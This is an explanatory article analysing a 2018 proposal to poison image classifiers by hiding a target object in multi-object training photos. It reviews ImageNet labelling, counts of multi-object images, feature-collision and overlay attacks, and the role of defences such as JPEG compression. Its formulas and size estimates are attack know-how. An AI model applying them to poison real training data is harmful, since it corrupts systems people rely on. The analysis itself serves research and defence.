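# Hiding a target object in multi-object training images: a form of data poisoning

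## Data poisoning and the 2018 proposal to hide a target among other objects

Hiding a target object in multi-object training images is a form of data poisoning proposed in 2018 for use against image classifiers. Data poisoning is the practice of changing or adding training examples so that the trained model makes errors the attacker wants. The proposal relies on many photographs showing several objects, while the datasets for training classifiers often label only one.

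An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "aeroplane". The classifier is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training goes through a collection of labelled pictures and adjusts the parameters a little each time, so that the network's answers come to match the labels without anyone writing rules for telling the classes apart. The two collections that matter most for the proposal are ImageNet and CIFAR-10. ImageNet, in its usual form, holds more than a million photographs from the web, sorted into a thousand classes with one label per photograph. CIFAR-10 is much smaller and holds thumbnail pictures in ten classes, including frogs and aeroplanes.

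Large-scale training data often comes from the internet, and Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* that it may include material from untrusted third parties. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. Some attackers want to ruin a model, and the drop in accuracy usually exposes them. Others want a wrong answer on a few chosen inputs and normal behaviour on everything else, which is much harder to notice. The hidden-object proposal is an attack of this second kind. NIST also regards poisoning as difficult to mount in the real world, because the attacker needs some control over training. The real incidents it lists involved no photograph classifiers, only a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service, all of which kept learning from new material after release.

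### One aeroplane, one frog

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label one particular photograph of an aeroplane "frog". That photograph is the target, a term that also covers a particular object or person the attacker wants misclassified. The attacker alters a correctly labelled photograph of a frog, called the base image, to make a poison. The poison is clean-label if a human reviewer would still accept "frog" as its label.

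The vocabulary and the hidden-object proposal both come from *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018). They test an attack by training a model on the clean data plus the poisons, then showing it the original, unaltered aeroplane image. The attack succeeds only if the model classifies the aeroplane as a frog, so a different mistake, such as "bird", counts as a failure.

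Papers use the term "target class" in two ways. Shafahi and colleagues use it for the target's true class, here aeroplanes. In much of the other literature, including most work on backdoors, it means the class the attacker wants the model to predict, here frogs.

A cruder way to get the same wrong answer is to add the aeroplane photograph to the training set with the label "frog". A large network can memorise odd examples, so it would probably learn this one and repeat the wrong label when it saw the aeroplane again. NIST calls such label-flipping effective wherever the attacker controls the labels, and says this is why research on targeted poisoning mostly assumes that the attacker does not control them. The mislabelled photograph is also easy to notice for anyone who looks through the images labelled "frog".

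A backdoor is a learned response to a trigger, a pattern or object that must also be present when the model is in use. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports experiments with one of the simplest kinds, at poisoning rates of 5, 10 and 20 per cent. The experimenters put a white square, three pixels on a side, into the bottom-right corner of the selected training images and changed the labels of those images to a single class. They then added the same square to test images to see whether the model would return that class. A trigger can also be a physical object, and NIST mentions sunglasses and earrings in attacks on face recognition. Some backdoors work with correct labels, though they typically need more poisoned examples. Shafahi and colleagues regard the need for a trigger at test time as a serious limitation. Their example is a face recognition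 system at a staffed security desk, where an attacker may have no way to alter what the camera records.

Targeted clean-label poisoning does without false labels and without a trigger. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) lists four marks of it: the attacker keeps the changes to each image within a limit, adds no trigger in training or in use, leaves the labels alone and does not degrade the model's general performance. The mathematics is short. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, slightly simplified, training on *n* images chooses the parameters

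$$\theta' = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where *f* is the network, *x* an image, *y* its label, and the loss *ℓ* a number that grows as the network's answer departs from the label. The attacker changes a few of the images, touches none of the labels, and wants the trained network to have a small loss on the pair "target image, frog". The target itself never appears in the sum. Whatever wrong lesson the model learns about the aeroplane, it has to learn from pictures of frogs.

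| Attack | What the attacker does to the training images | Training labels | Image at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled copy | Adds the target itself | Attacker must control them | Untouched |
| Backdoor | Puts a trigger into some of them | Attacker usually must control them | Must contain the trigger |
| Targeted clean-label poisoning | Alters or adds a few base images | Attacker needs no control | Untouched |

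In exchange, the clean-label attacker usually needs to know more. Shafahi and colleagues assume an attacker who has never seen the rest of the training data but knows the network and its parameters. They think this is reasonable because so many developers start from the same few public networks. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the training set. Clean-label attacks do not depend on a pre-trained network, since *MetaPoison* (2020) reports success against networks that the victim trains from scratch.

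### Five sentences in an appendix

The poisons in the 2018 paper are images of frogs, dogs and fish with small calculated changes that bring them close to the target in the network's internal representation. The harder experiments also blend a faint, transparent copy of the target over the whole base image. The paper calls this copy a watermark, but "overlay" is less confusing because the copy does not mark ownership. Appendix G says that frog images with an aeroplane overlay do not always look clean, and then briefly proposes hiding the target among other objects instead.

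The 2018 proposal notes that many ImageNet photographs contain objects of several classes but have a single label. In these images, an attacker could add the target, or parts of it, "in a place where it seems innocuous" and at a higher opacity, meaning that more of each blended pixel comes from the target. One example is the aeroplane again, now in the background of a frog picture. In the other, the attacker adds images of Bob to group photos that include Alice, so that a model mistakes Bob for Alice.

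The labels in both examples are still correct, since the frog picture shows a frog and Alice is in the group photo. An ordinary clean-label poison is hard to notice because the alteration is faint, but a hidden object may be in plain view and go unnoticed because it looks like ordinary background. The proposal therefore gives up the tight limit on pixel changes, the first of the characteristics that *Have You Poisoned My Data?* lists, and relies on the reviewer thinking that the object belongs in the photograph.

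Of the two examples in the appendix, Bob is harder to target than the aeroplane. The aeroplane is a single photograph, so the attacker can paste the exact image that the model will see later into the training images. Bob will stand in front of a camera in new light and at a new angle, and the model must still misclassify him. Chen and colleagues studied this problem for conventional clean-label poisons, using photographs of a car from different sides. Poisons made with Witches' Brew, the strongest earlier method they knew of, worked mainly when the range of test views included the view the attacker had used. Their own method did better, and in a separate test with varying backgrounds and lighting it succeeded 54.92 per cent of the time. Those poisons carry faint perturbations and no hidden object, so the figure does not apply directly to Bob, but it suggests that one pasted photograph of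 him might not be enough.

Shafahi and colleagues did not test either example, and none of their other experiments put a visible copy of a target into the sort of photograph the suggestion is about. They used ImageNet photographs only for a dog-versus-fish task and a variant that added cats, both with small pixel changes and no overlay. They used overlays only on CIFAR-10, whose thumbnails leave little room for a background.

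To test this directly, an experimenter would place the target in the background of some base images, keep their labels, train an ordinary classifier on them with the rest of the data, and then show the classifier the untouched target. Searches of the research literature and the wider web up to October 2026 found no paper reporting such a test. The searches did not cover every work that cites the 2018 paper, so a small test may exist.

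Several experiments come near the 2018 proposal. The closest is *PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022), which joins the target image and an image of the wanted class into one picture, side by side or one above the other, and reports high success rates. But it attacks contrastive learning, which trains a model on unlabelled pictures to give similar features to two views of the same picture. The 2018 proposal depends on the poison having a correct label, and that stage of training uses no labels. *CorruptEncoder* (2022) also attacks contrastive learning and places an object in a background scene, but it adds a trigger, which makes it a backdoor attack. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) describes an attack by Lin and colleagues in which the trigger is a combination of ordinary objects. The poisoned model outputs "bird" when an aeroplane and a car appear together, so here too the attacker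 has to arrange the test image.

There is even less evidence for the case of Bob and Alice. *Different Defects, Different Effects* (Dias, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) audited a face dataset of about 5.2 million images and flagged those whose second-largest face covered more than 15 per cent of the area of the largest. The paper did not train a separate model without these images because they made up too small a fraction of the dataset, and nobody had planted the extra faces.

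Filling the gap by analogy would be risky. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) put existing poisoning and backdoor attacks through common tests and found the results highly sensitive to the details of the set-up. Success with overlays, or with two pictures joined into one, is therefore a reason to run the missing experiment but a weak guide to its result.

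### What the idea needs

The aeroplane behind the frog has its effect only if someone collects the doctored photograph, its label stays "frog", the model learns from the aeroplane as well as the frog, and nobody removes the photograph before training.

An attacker has little control over whether poisoned images are collected for training. Shafahi and colleagues imagine an attacker leaving them on the web until a data-gathering bot finds them, which can only work if somebody is still building or updating the dataset.

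The attack can backfire if the labeller chooses "aeroplane", the target's true class. The picture then becomes a correctly labelled training example of the target, which makes the model more likely to classify the target correctly. Much the same could happen in a dataset that allows several labels per picture and records both objects.

A reviewer or software may remove poisoned images. Raising the opacity makes the aeroplane easier for either to detect, so the attacker is assuming that nobody will find a visible aeroplane odd.

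Learning from the hidden object is the condition most open to doubt. In a mislabelled copy, the aeroplane is the only object, so the network can fit the label "frog" only by associating it with the aeroplane. The hidden-object version also contains a real frog, so the network can fit the label using the frog alone. Chen and colleagues make a related point about their own clean-label images, saying that a correctly labelled image tends to produce a small gradient (the adjustment that training makes to the parameters in response to an example), which may be too weak to counteract the clean data. Here, the clean data includes all the aeroplanes labelled "aeroplane".

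However, a network at the start of training cannot yet recognise a frog, and a single label does not indicate which of two objects it refers to. If enough poisons show the same aeroplane, the network might learn some association between the aeroplane and the label. The missing experiment would have to measure whether that association survives the rest of training.

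## How many ImageNet images show several objects, and what their single label means

ImageNet has many multi-object images, which show objects of more than one class, because its builders did not ask annotators to list every object in an image.

### How ImageNet got its labels

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) took the classes for ImageNet from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. They searched for each class's synonyms on several image search engines. To find more pictures, they added words from the parent class, searching for "whippet dog" as well as "whippet", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced an average of more than 10,000 candidate photographs per class, but most were unusable because only about 10 per cent of image search results at the time were accurate.

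*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that ImageNet's builders searched for a class and proposed it as the label of every picture they retrieved. People then decided only whether to keep each picture under that label.

These people were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts about 49,000 of them, from 167 countries. Each worker saw candidate photographs and the definition of one class, with a link to Wikipedia, and checked whether each photograph contained objects of that class. Deng and colleagues wanted varied pictures, so they encouraged workers to select images "regardless of occlusions, number of objects and clutter in the scene".

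Several workers judged each photograph, and it entered the dataset only if a convincing majority said yes. The number of votes needed depended on the class. At least ten workers voted on each image in an initial sample, and Deng and colleagues used their votes to estimate how likely an image was to be correct after each pattern of yes and no votes. Two yes votes with no dissent meant a probability of 0.97 for "cat" but only 0.83 for "Burmese cat", a breed that many people cannot recognise. Workers then voted on each remaining image until the votes reached a fixed level of confidence.

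Suppose a search for "frog" had returned a photograph of a frog with an aeroplane in the sky behind it. The workers would have read the definition of a frog, found one in the picture and voted yes. Nobody would have asked them about aeroplanes, and their instructions told them to ignore clutter. If a search for "aeroplane" had returned the same photograph, the workers could have approved that label just as correctly.

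ImageNet's workers could only accept or reject the class they were shown, so there was little risk that a labeller would pick the target's true class. An image's label depended on which search found it. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), that depended on the description or category attached to the image at its source, often the photo-sharing site Flickr.

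### What the label means

An ImageNet label of "frog" means that at least one frog is visible. The frog need not be the largest object, and the image may also contain objects from the other 999 classes.

In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain that they labelled only one class per image because labelling every object in so many photographs would have been very expensive. They illustrate the resulting ambiguity with a photograph labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple, where nothing in the image indicates which fruit a program should name. They therefore let each program give up to five answers per image and counted the image as correct if any of them matched the label.

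The remedy applies to scoring and leaves training as it was. In ordinary training the network gives each class *c* a probability *p*, the probabilities add up to one, and the loss for an image with label *y* is

$$\ell = -\log p_y, \qquad \sum_{c=1}^{1000} p_c = 1$$

The loss falls only when the probability of the labelled class rises, and the other classes, including "apple", must lose that probability. Training treats "strawberry" as the only right answer, although the workers confirmed only that a strawberry was there. For the frog photograph, the same loss pushes the network to give "aeroplane" a low probability even though an aeroplane is in view. The hidden-object proposal relies on this mismatch between how people checked the labels and how training uses them.

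ImageNet could have many multi-object images and still do very well in its builders' own quality checks, because an image passes if it contains the labelled object, whatever else it shows. A photograph of a strawberry and an apple, for example, passes with the label "strawberry". Deng and colleagues had an independent group check images from 80 classes at each level of the hierarchy, and on average 99.7 per cent were correct. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 images from the competition's test set and found 5 errors.

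### Counts of multi-object images

Several teams have since relabelled ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 images that researchers use to test models, allowing more than one class per image. The most complete count comes from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, August 2026), which provides new labels for the whole set and a box around each labelled object. The new labels show more than one class in 16,666 images, or 33.3 per cent. About half of these have exactly two labels, and 970 have six or more.

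Volkov and colleagues also list the shares found in four earlier re-annotations. These are *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, *Are We Done with ImageNet?* by Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* by Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), and *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021). The same research group had already published a count for 625 of the thousand classes in March 2026, in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* by Kisel, Volkov and colleagues.

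There are also two figures for ImageNetV2, a newer test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built it by repeating the original collection and voting as closely as they could. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, give one figure of their own and take the other from Shankar and colleagues, who are also their source for the 30.0 per cent for the validation set.

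| Work | Year | Test set | Images checked | Share with several labels | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | 2021 | Validation | 5,440 | 11.0% | Search for wrong labels |
| Beyer and colleagues | 2020 | Validation | 50,000 | 14.9% | New labels for the full set |
| Shankar and colleagues | 2020 | Validation | 20,000 | 18.3% | Relabelling with several labels allowed |
| *From ImageNet to Image Classification* | 2020 | Validation | 10,000 | 21.6% | Several annotators per image |
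| Shankar and colleagues | 2020 | Validation | 1,000 | 30.0% | Manual labelling of a random sample |
| Volkov and colleagues | 2026 | Validation | 50,000 | 33.3% | Trained annotators with model suggestions |
| Kisel and colleagues | 2026 | Validation, 625 classes | 31,250 | 37.9% | Trained annotators with model suggestions |
| Shankar and colleagues | 2020 | ImageNetV2 | 1,000 | 34.4% | Manual labelling of a random sample |
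| Anzaku and colleagues | 2024 | ImageNetV2 | about 9,900 | about 48% | Refined labels, several allowed |

### Why the counts differ

The lowest figure, 11.0 per cent, is a poor estimate for ImageNet as a whole because it comes from an unusual set of images, the 5,440 from the search for wrong labels. EVA-02, one of the strongest ImageNet classifiers, matches the original label on only 63 per cent of these images, compared with about 91 per cent of the validation set.

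A smaller discrepancy comes from different denominators. Volkov and colleagues and Anzaku and colleagues both use the labels from Beyer and colleagues, and both count the same 7,443 multi-label images. Volkov and colleagues divide by all 50,000 images and get 14.9 per cent, while Anzaku and colleagues divide by the 46,837 that received at least one label and get about 16 per cent.

How thoroughly annotators search each image matters much more. Volkov and colleagues attribute their high share of multi-object images to their aim of labelling every visible object. Their annotators zoomed in and found a minivan and a car wheel in a photograph of a balloon, and a T-shirt and a sock in one of a fountain. Some of these objects were only a few dozen pixels across and recognisable only from the rest of the scene, so the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. The team then changed the rule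 to cover only objects that stand out on first viewing. They are still checking the images a second time but expect only minor changes. The count depends partly on the smallest object that annotators label, and a network probably learns little from a minivan a few dozen pixels across.

People also find more objects when software suggests what to look for, since nobody can remember a thousand class names. Volkov and colleagues showed their annotators five possible objects from a detection program and twenty guesses from an image classifier, with example pictures for each guess. For the second check they used suggestions from multimodal language models, which work with both images and text. They acknowledge that suggestions may bias annotators towards particular labels, but people miss objects without them. When Kisel and colleagues asked annotators to look again at images where GPT-4o disagreed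 with their labels, the annotators adopted or added the model's answer in about half of the difficult cases. The older, lower counts therefore probably left out many second objects.

Counting labels instead of objects overstates how many images show several objects. A single agaric gets two labels, because agarics are a kind of mushroom and ImageNet has a class for each. A woollen cardigan also gets two, because "wool" is a class. In the data from Volkov and colleagues, counting only the 15,754 images where a second class has its own box lowers the share from 33.3 to 31.5 per cent. Some of these second boxes still surround part of the first object, such as the space bar of a keyboard. Near-synonyms like "laptop" and "notebook" could also inflate a count, but Volkov and colleagues told their annotators to choose one name from each such pair.

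Kisel and colleagues have the highest figure for the validation set partly because they left out most wild animals, since telling similar species apart takes expert knowledge. Subtracting their count from the later total for all classes leaves about 4,800 multi-label images among the 18,750 in the excluded classes, or about 26 per cent. This estimate is rough because the researchers revised labels between the two publications, but it suggests that wildlife photographs contain a second class less often than pictures of household objects do. The frog in the 2018 example probably belongs to the classes with fewer second objects.

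Most of the difference between the 16 per cent that Anzaku and colleagues found for the validation set and the 30.0 per cent that Shankar and colleagues found must come from how people labelled the images. Anzaku and colleagues suggest that the figures differ partly because the 30.0 per cent comes from a sample of 1,000 images, but the margin of error for a random sample of that size is only about three percentage points either way. Labelling must also explain most of the gap between 16 per cent for the validation set and 48 per cent for ImageNetV2, since different teams labelled the two sets. When Shankar and colleagues labelled samples from both sets, they found 30.0 and 34.4 per cent, a difference barely larger than chance would produce.

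A reasonable estimate is therefore that about three in ten images in the validation set show several objects. The 2026 counts are the most careful, and the remaining doubts are more about tiny objects and parts of objects than about whether multi-object images are common.

Volkov and colleagues, who relabelled the images, judge about 12 per cent of the original labels to be wrong, far more than the 0.3 per cent that Russakovsky and colleagues found. Some of the corrections need specialist knowledge, such as changing a photograph's label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder", a snake that looks almost the same. The team also rewrote class definitions to fit the pictures people had collected. In 1,387 of the multi-label images, the original label matches none of the new ones.

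### The training set

All the counts above describe test images, and Volkov and colleagues make no claims about the training set, where an attacker would put poisoned images. The training set has 1,281,167 photographs, with between 732 and 1,300 in each class.

Russakovsky and colleagues collected boxes for 523,966 training images, but workers drew them only around objects of the labelled class, so the boxes don't show how many images also contain objects of other classes. In an image labelled "strawberry" that also shows an apple, workers would have boxed each strawberry but not the apple. Other researchers have relabelled training images automatically, sometimes with separate labels for regions of an image, but those labels are model predictions, with no human count to support them.

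The training set probably has a similar share of multi-object images, because it went through much the same process. Russakovsky and colleagues took the training images from the larger ImageNet collection, then gathered the validation and test images with the same kinds of search and the same voting. Shankar and colleagues' comparison also suggests that repeating this process changes the share by only a few percentage points. However, *Flaws of ImageNet* describes the collection of the evaluation images only as an attempt to replicate the original process, and Volkov and colleagues credit that paper with finding systematic differences between the training and validation sets.

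If the validation shares also held for the training set, it would contain about 190,000 multi-label images using Beyer and colleagues' estimate of 14.9 per cent, or about 430,000 using Volkov and colleagues' estimate of 33.3 per cent. These are extrapolations, but even the lower number would mean that someone auditing ImageNet could not treat a second object alone as a sign of poisoning.

### Which classes appear together

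Whether a particular object would look normal in a particular photograph depends on which classes tend to appear together, which can't be determined from the overall share of multi-object images. The evidence on this is mostly examples. Volkov and colleagues show a photograph labelled "computer mouse" that also contains a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a window shade. A barbershop has a television, a vase and two kinds of clock. Other examples pair sunscreen with a bikini, a Persian cat with a carton, and a computer screen with a keyboard. Kisel and colleagues give the example of a T-shirt in a photograph labelled "sunglasses". Most of these pairs come from ordinary rooms or from what people wear.

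Russakovsky and colleagues built a separate dataset for object detection, the task of finding every object in a picture. To get scenes with several objects, they searched Flickr for phrases such as "kitchenette" and "Australian zoo", and for pairs of classes such as "tiger lion". When they reused validation and test images from the classification task, they discarded those in which the labelled object filled more than half the picture, because such images were unlikely to show other objects of interest. Images like these, such as a close-up of a frog, would also leave an attacker little background to use.

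Volkov and colleagues have released all their annotations, so anyone could count how often each pair of classes appears together in the validation set. The useful number for the hidden-object proposal would be the share of images with the base image's label that also show the target's class. That share is probably high for keyboards in photographs labelled "computer mouse" and probably close to zero for aeroplanes in photographs of frogs. An aeroplane in a frog photograph could therefore look odd even though multi-object images are common in ImageNet.

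## How a transparent overlay works, and what changes when it becomes a small object

Shafahi and colleagues introduced the transparent overlay because an earlier technique, feature collision, failed when training could change the whole network. Whether a small opaque object could have the same effect depends on why the overlay worked.

### Feature collision

Most of an image classifier's layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the final layer uses those numbers to score each class. Feature space is the space of all such lists. Frog photographs lie close together in it even when their pixels have little in common, and aeroplane photographs lie close together somewhere else. The final layer sets the boundaries between these groups.

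Two pictures can look quite different and still have almost the same features. To make a poison, Shafahi and colleagues start from a base image *b* and search for a picture that looks like *b* but has nearly the same features as the target *t*:

$$x_p = \arg\min_{x}\; \|f(x)-f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

Here *f*(*x*) means the network's features for *x*, not its final output. The first term is the squared distance to the target in feature space, and the second is the squared distance to the base image in pixels. The number *β* sets the balance between them, so a large *β* keeps the poison looking like an ordinary frog, while a small one lets its features come closer to the aeroplane's. The search alternates between small steps that bring the features closer to the target's and small steps that pull the pixels back towards the frog. The attacker needs the network's parameters to compute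 *f*.

A clean network would classify the finished poison as an aeroplane, but a human reviewer would see a frog and accept the frog label. Training then has to fit that label. If the features are fixed, only the decision boundary can move, and it shifts until the poison is on the frog side. The target is at almost the same point in feature space, so it usually ends up on the frog side too.

A short formula, which follows from the standard training loss although the 2018 paper does not contain it, shows what the collision achieves. When training changes only the final layer, one step on the poison, labelled "frog", raises the target's frog score by

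$$\Delta s_{\text{frog}}(t) = \eta\,\big(1-P_{\text{frog}}(x_p)\big)\; f(x_p)\cdot f(t)$$

where *η* is the size of the step and *P* is the probability of "frog" that the network currently gives the poison. The last part is the overlap between the two lists of features, found by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The poison has a large effect if the network does not yet think it is a frog and if its features resemble the target's. Feature collision achieves both at once.

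The first experiment used InceptionV3, a network already trained on ImageNet, and retrained only its final layer to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. Shafahi and colleagues targeted each of 1,099 test images separately, adding one poison image to the training data each time. The attack succeeded every time, whereas an earlier method by Koh and Liang had succeeded 57 per cent of the time on the same task. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6 per cent, and accuracy on other test images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The decision boundary turned by an average of 23 degrees, mostly during the first pass through the data.

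The perfect score is largely due to the small training set. The final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 images to fit, including the poison, so it could fit every image exactly. Shafahi and colleagues point this out and warn that 100 per cent is not generally possible.

A recent repetition on a larger dataset succeeded much less often. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, ran feature collision against CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons and no defence, again retraining on top of fixed features. The attack succeeded in 15, 25 and 35 per cent of 20 trials when each pixel value could change by at most 8, 16 and 22 out of 255, respectively. The final layer of their network, ResNet-18, takes 512 features and has ten classes, so it has about 5,000 weights for 50,000 training images. It can no longer fit each image separately, which probably explains much of the drop, although the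 network and the task also differ.

### When training can change every layer

Developers often retrain every layer, which also changes the features. Shafahi and colleagues tested this case by training a small network, already trained on CIFAR-10, for ten more passes over the data with the poisons included.

An attack using a single poisoned frog image failed. Before retraining, the image's features, *f*(*x<sub>p</sub>*), coincided with those of the target aeroplane, *f*(*t*). Retraining moved the poisoned image's features back among the frogs but hardly moved the boundary, and the aeroplane stayed among the aeroplanes. According to Shafahi and colleagues, the small pixel changes had exploited imperfections in the network's early layers, and training on the image with its "frog" label corrected those imperfections.

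The overlay counters this by putting some of the target's real content into the poison. The attacker first blends the two pictures,

$$b' = \gamma\, t + (1-\gamma)\, b$$

and then runs the feature-collision search from *b′* instead of *b*. At an opacity *γ* of 30 per cent, every pixel is three parts aeroplane to seven parts frog. Retraining can correct a flaw in the early layers, but the faint aeroplane really is in the picture.

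With a 30 per cent overlay and 50 poisons, each made from a different base image, the attack made the network label a bird as a dog about 60 per cent of the time. The figure was 53 per cent for randomly chosen aeroplanes and poisoned frogs. Each figure comes from 30 trials, so the difference is about two trials. The success rate rose with the number of poisons and fell when the opacity dropped to 20 per cent.

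The network's final boundary moved by only a fraction of a degree in these experiments. Instead, the target's features shifted with those of the poisons into the frog group. To prevent this, the network would have had to learn features that distinguish the aeroplane from all 50 poisoned frogs at once. Separating it from one poisoned frog is easy, but separating it from 50 varied frogs that all contain traces of it is harder, at least for a network of this size.

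Shafahi and colleagues then removed one ingredient of the attack at a time. Their target was an aeroplane image that the clean network classified as an aeroplane with roughly 70 per cent probability. The full attack with 50 poisons succeeded. It failed without the overlay, when all the poisons came from one base image, and when the overlay was used without the feature-collision search. They report this for only one target. *MetaPoison* later confirmed that the method fails without the overlay, and found that feature collision never succeeded when the network started from random parameters.

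The most relevant result for a hidden object is that the overlay failed without the feature-collision search. Fifty correctly labelled frogs, each with a visible trace of the aeroplane, did not change how the network classified that aeroplane. Simply pasting an aeroplane into frog photographs would omit the same search. The 2018 suggestion, as worded, includes the search, because it puts the aeroplane in the background of "a poisoned frog instance". The object would replace the overlay, but the faint calculated changes would remain. The attacker would therefore still need to know the network or a close substitute, which makes pasting much less simple than it appears.

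### From an overlay to an object

The overlay formula can also be written as *b* + *γ*(*t* − *b*), which moves every pixel of the frog picture 30 per cent of the way towards the aeroplane picture. The hidden-object version does the same within one region:

$$b_{\text{local}} = b + \gamma\, M\,(t' - b)$$

*M* is a mask that equals 1 inside the chosen region and 0 everywhere else, and *t′* is the target after the attacker shrinks it and moves it into that region. If the region is the whole picture and the target keeps its size, the formula gives the original overlay. If the region is smaller and *γ* is 1, it gives an opaque aeroplane in an otherwise unchanged frog photograph.

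A transparent overlay and a small opaque object can alter an image by the same total amount. Suppose the frog and aeroplane pictures differ by a similar amount at every pixel. An overlay changes each pixel by *γ* times that difference, so the squared distance between the original and altered images is *γ*² times the squared distance between the two pictures. An opaque object completely replaces only the pixels it covers, so its squared distance is proportional to its area. The two distances are equal when the object covers *γ*² of the picture. For a 30 per cent overlay, this is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. In a 224 by 224 pixel picture, a common input size for ImageNet networks, 9 per cent is about 4,500 pixels, or a square of 67 by 67.

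| Opacity of the overlay | Area of an opaque object with the same squared distance | Size in a 224 by 224 picture |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 45 by 45 pixels |
| 30% | 9% | 67 by 67 pixels |
| 50% | 25% | 112 by 112 pixels |

In a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image, the square covering 9 per cent of the area would measure about 10 by 10 pixels, too small to show an aeroplane in much detail.

The difference between two real photographs varies from pixel to pixel. A white aeroplane pasted onto a bright sky changes few pixel values by much, while the same aeroplane pasted onto dark leaves changes them a lot. An attacker who cuts the aeroplane out along its edges also omits the sky around it, which the overlay includes. If the aeroplane fills only 40 per cent of its rectangle, the rectangle can be about 106 by 106 pixels before the aeroplane itself covers 9 per cent of the picture. People may not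 find the two changes equally visible even if their squared distances are equal.

### What the object loses

The small object probably affects the features less than an overlay with the same squared distance. The estimates that follow are calculated from simple assumptions, not measured.

Many ImageNet networks, including the ResNet family, end by dividing the picture into a 7 by 7 grid of cells. Each cell has its own list of features, and the network averages the 49 lists into one before the final layer. Each cell corresponds to a patch 32 pixels wide, so the 67-pixel aeroplane covers about 4 cells. If those 4 cells took on exactly the features of the full-size target and the other 45 did not change, the averaged features would move 8 per cent of the way from the frog to the target, leaving 84 per cent of the squared distance in feature space.

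If features mix in the same proportion as pixels, a 30 per cent overlay moves them 30 per cent of the way and leaves 49 per cent of the squared distance. An opaque object would have to cover 30 per cent of the picture to move them as far, which is a square of about 123 by 123 pixels. It would also change the picture more than three times as much as the overlay, measured in squared distance. In this simple model, the overlay shifts the features in proportion to *γ*, while an opaque object that changes the picture by the same squared distance shifts them only in proportion to *γ*².

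Real networks break both assumptions, which can weaken or strengthen the object's effect. A cell responds to parts of the picture beyond its own patch, so the aeroplane may affect more than four cells. Networks also do not respond in proportion to contrast. A faint aeroplane spread over a frog may barely register as an aeroplane, whereas a small, sharp one may produce a strong response in the cells it covers. Someone with a trained network could measure both shifts by computing each picture's features, without further training.

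Shrinking the target also removes detail. At 67 pixels across, it keeps about 30 per cent of its width and 9 per cent of its pixels, so features such as windows or lettering may disappear. Networks can also respond differently to the same object at different sizes, so what a network learns from a small aeroplane may not match the full-size photograph it is given later. Moving the object matters less in networks that average over their final grid of features, because averaging discards most of the information about position. It could matter more in the 2018 CIFAR-10 network, which fed that grid straight into layers with separate weights for each position.

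Finally, the frog stays almost intact, because the object leaves 91 per cent of the picture untouched, whereas the overlay fades the whole frog to 70 per cent. A network that can already recognise frogs will therefore probably be confident that the picture shows one. If it gives "frog" a probability of 0.95, the factor 1 − *P* in the formula is 0.05. With a successful feature collision, the network might give "frog" a probability of only 0.1, which makes the factor 0.9, or 18 times larger. A larger aeroplane would lower the network's confidence and strengthen the training signal, but it would also be easier to see.

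Random cropping changes these proportions again, because training may show the network a crop that contains mostly aeroplane or none of it.

### What the object might gain

The hidden object does have one advantage over faint pixel changes. Shafahi and colleagues found that training undoes a simple collision by repairing flaws in the early layers. An opaque aeroplane does not depend on such flaws, because its edges and colours are the ones the network uses to recognise any aeroplane. Training cannot discard these features without harming the network's performance on ordinary aeroplane photographs.

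The network can still fit the label from the frog alone, and it would then classify the target correctly, because the target contains no frog. The overlay has the same weakness in principle, but it mixes the aeroplane into every part of the frog, and the feature-collision search then removes much of the remaining difference.

An opaque object would also survive simple image processing better than faint changes do. Chen and colleagues compressed every training image as a JPEG before training, which cut the success rate of their own faint poisons from 90.13 to 0.07 per cent and the model's accuracy from 91.99 to 83.60 per cent. Storing fewer levels of brightness cut the success rate to 2.48 per cent and lowered accuracy by less, while blurring the images made almost no difference. None of these treatments would remove a visible aeroplane. But if a hidden object needs faint calculated changes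 to work, as the overlay apparently did, compression could still disable the attack.

### Methods that no longer need the overlay

Later methods replaced the overlay with better ways of calculating the faint changes. The first step was to use several poisons together. A final layer that labels a group of points "frog" must also label every point between them "frog", so the attacker can surround the target with poisons in feature space instead of placing one on top of it. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, put the target at the centre of the group by minimising

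$$\Big\| f(t) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} f(x_j) \Big\|^2$$

where the *x<sub>j</sub>* are the *k* poisons. Only their average has to match the target. An earlier version by Zhu and colleagues also surrounded the target but tended to leave it near the edge of the group, where a small difference between the attacker's network and the victim's could put it outside.

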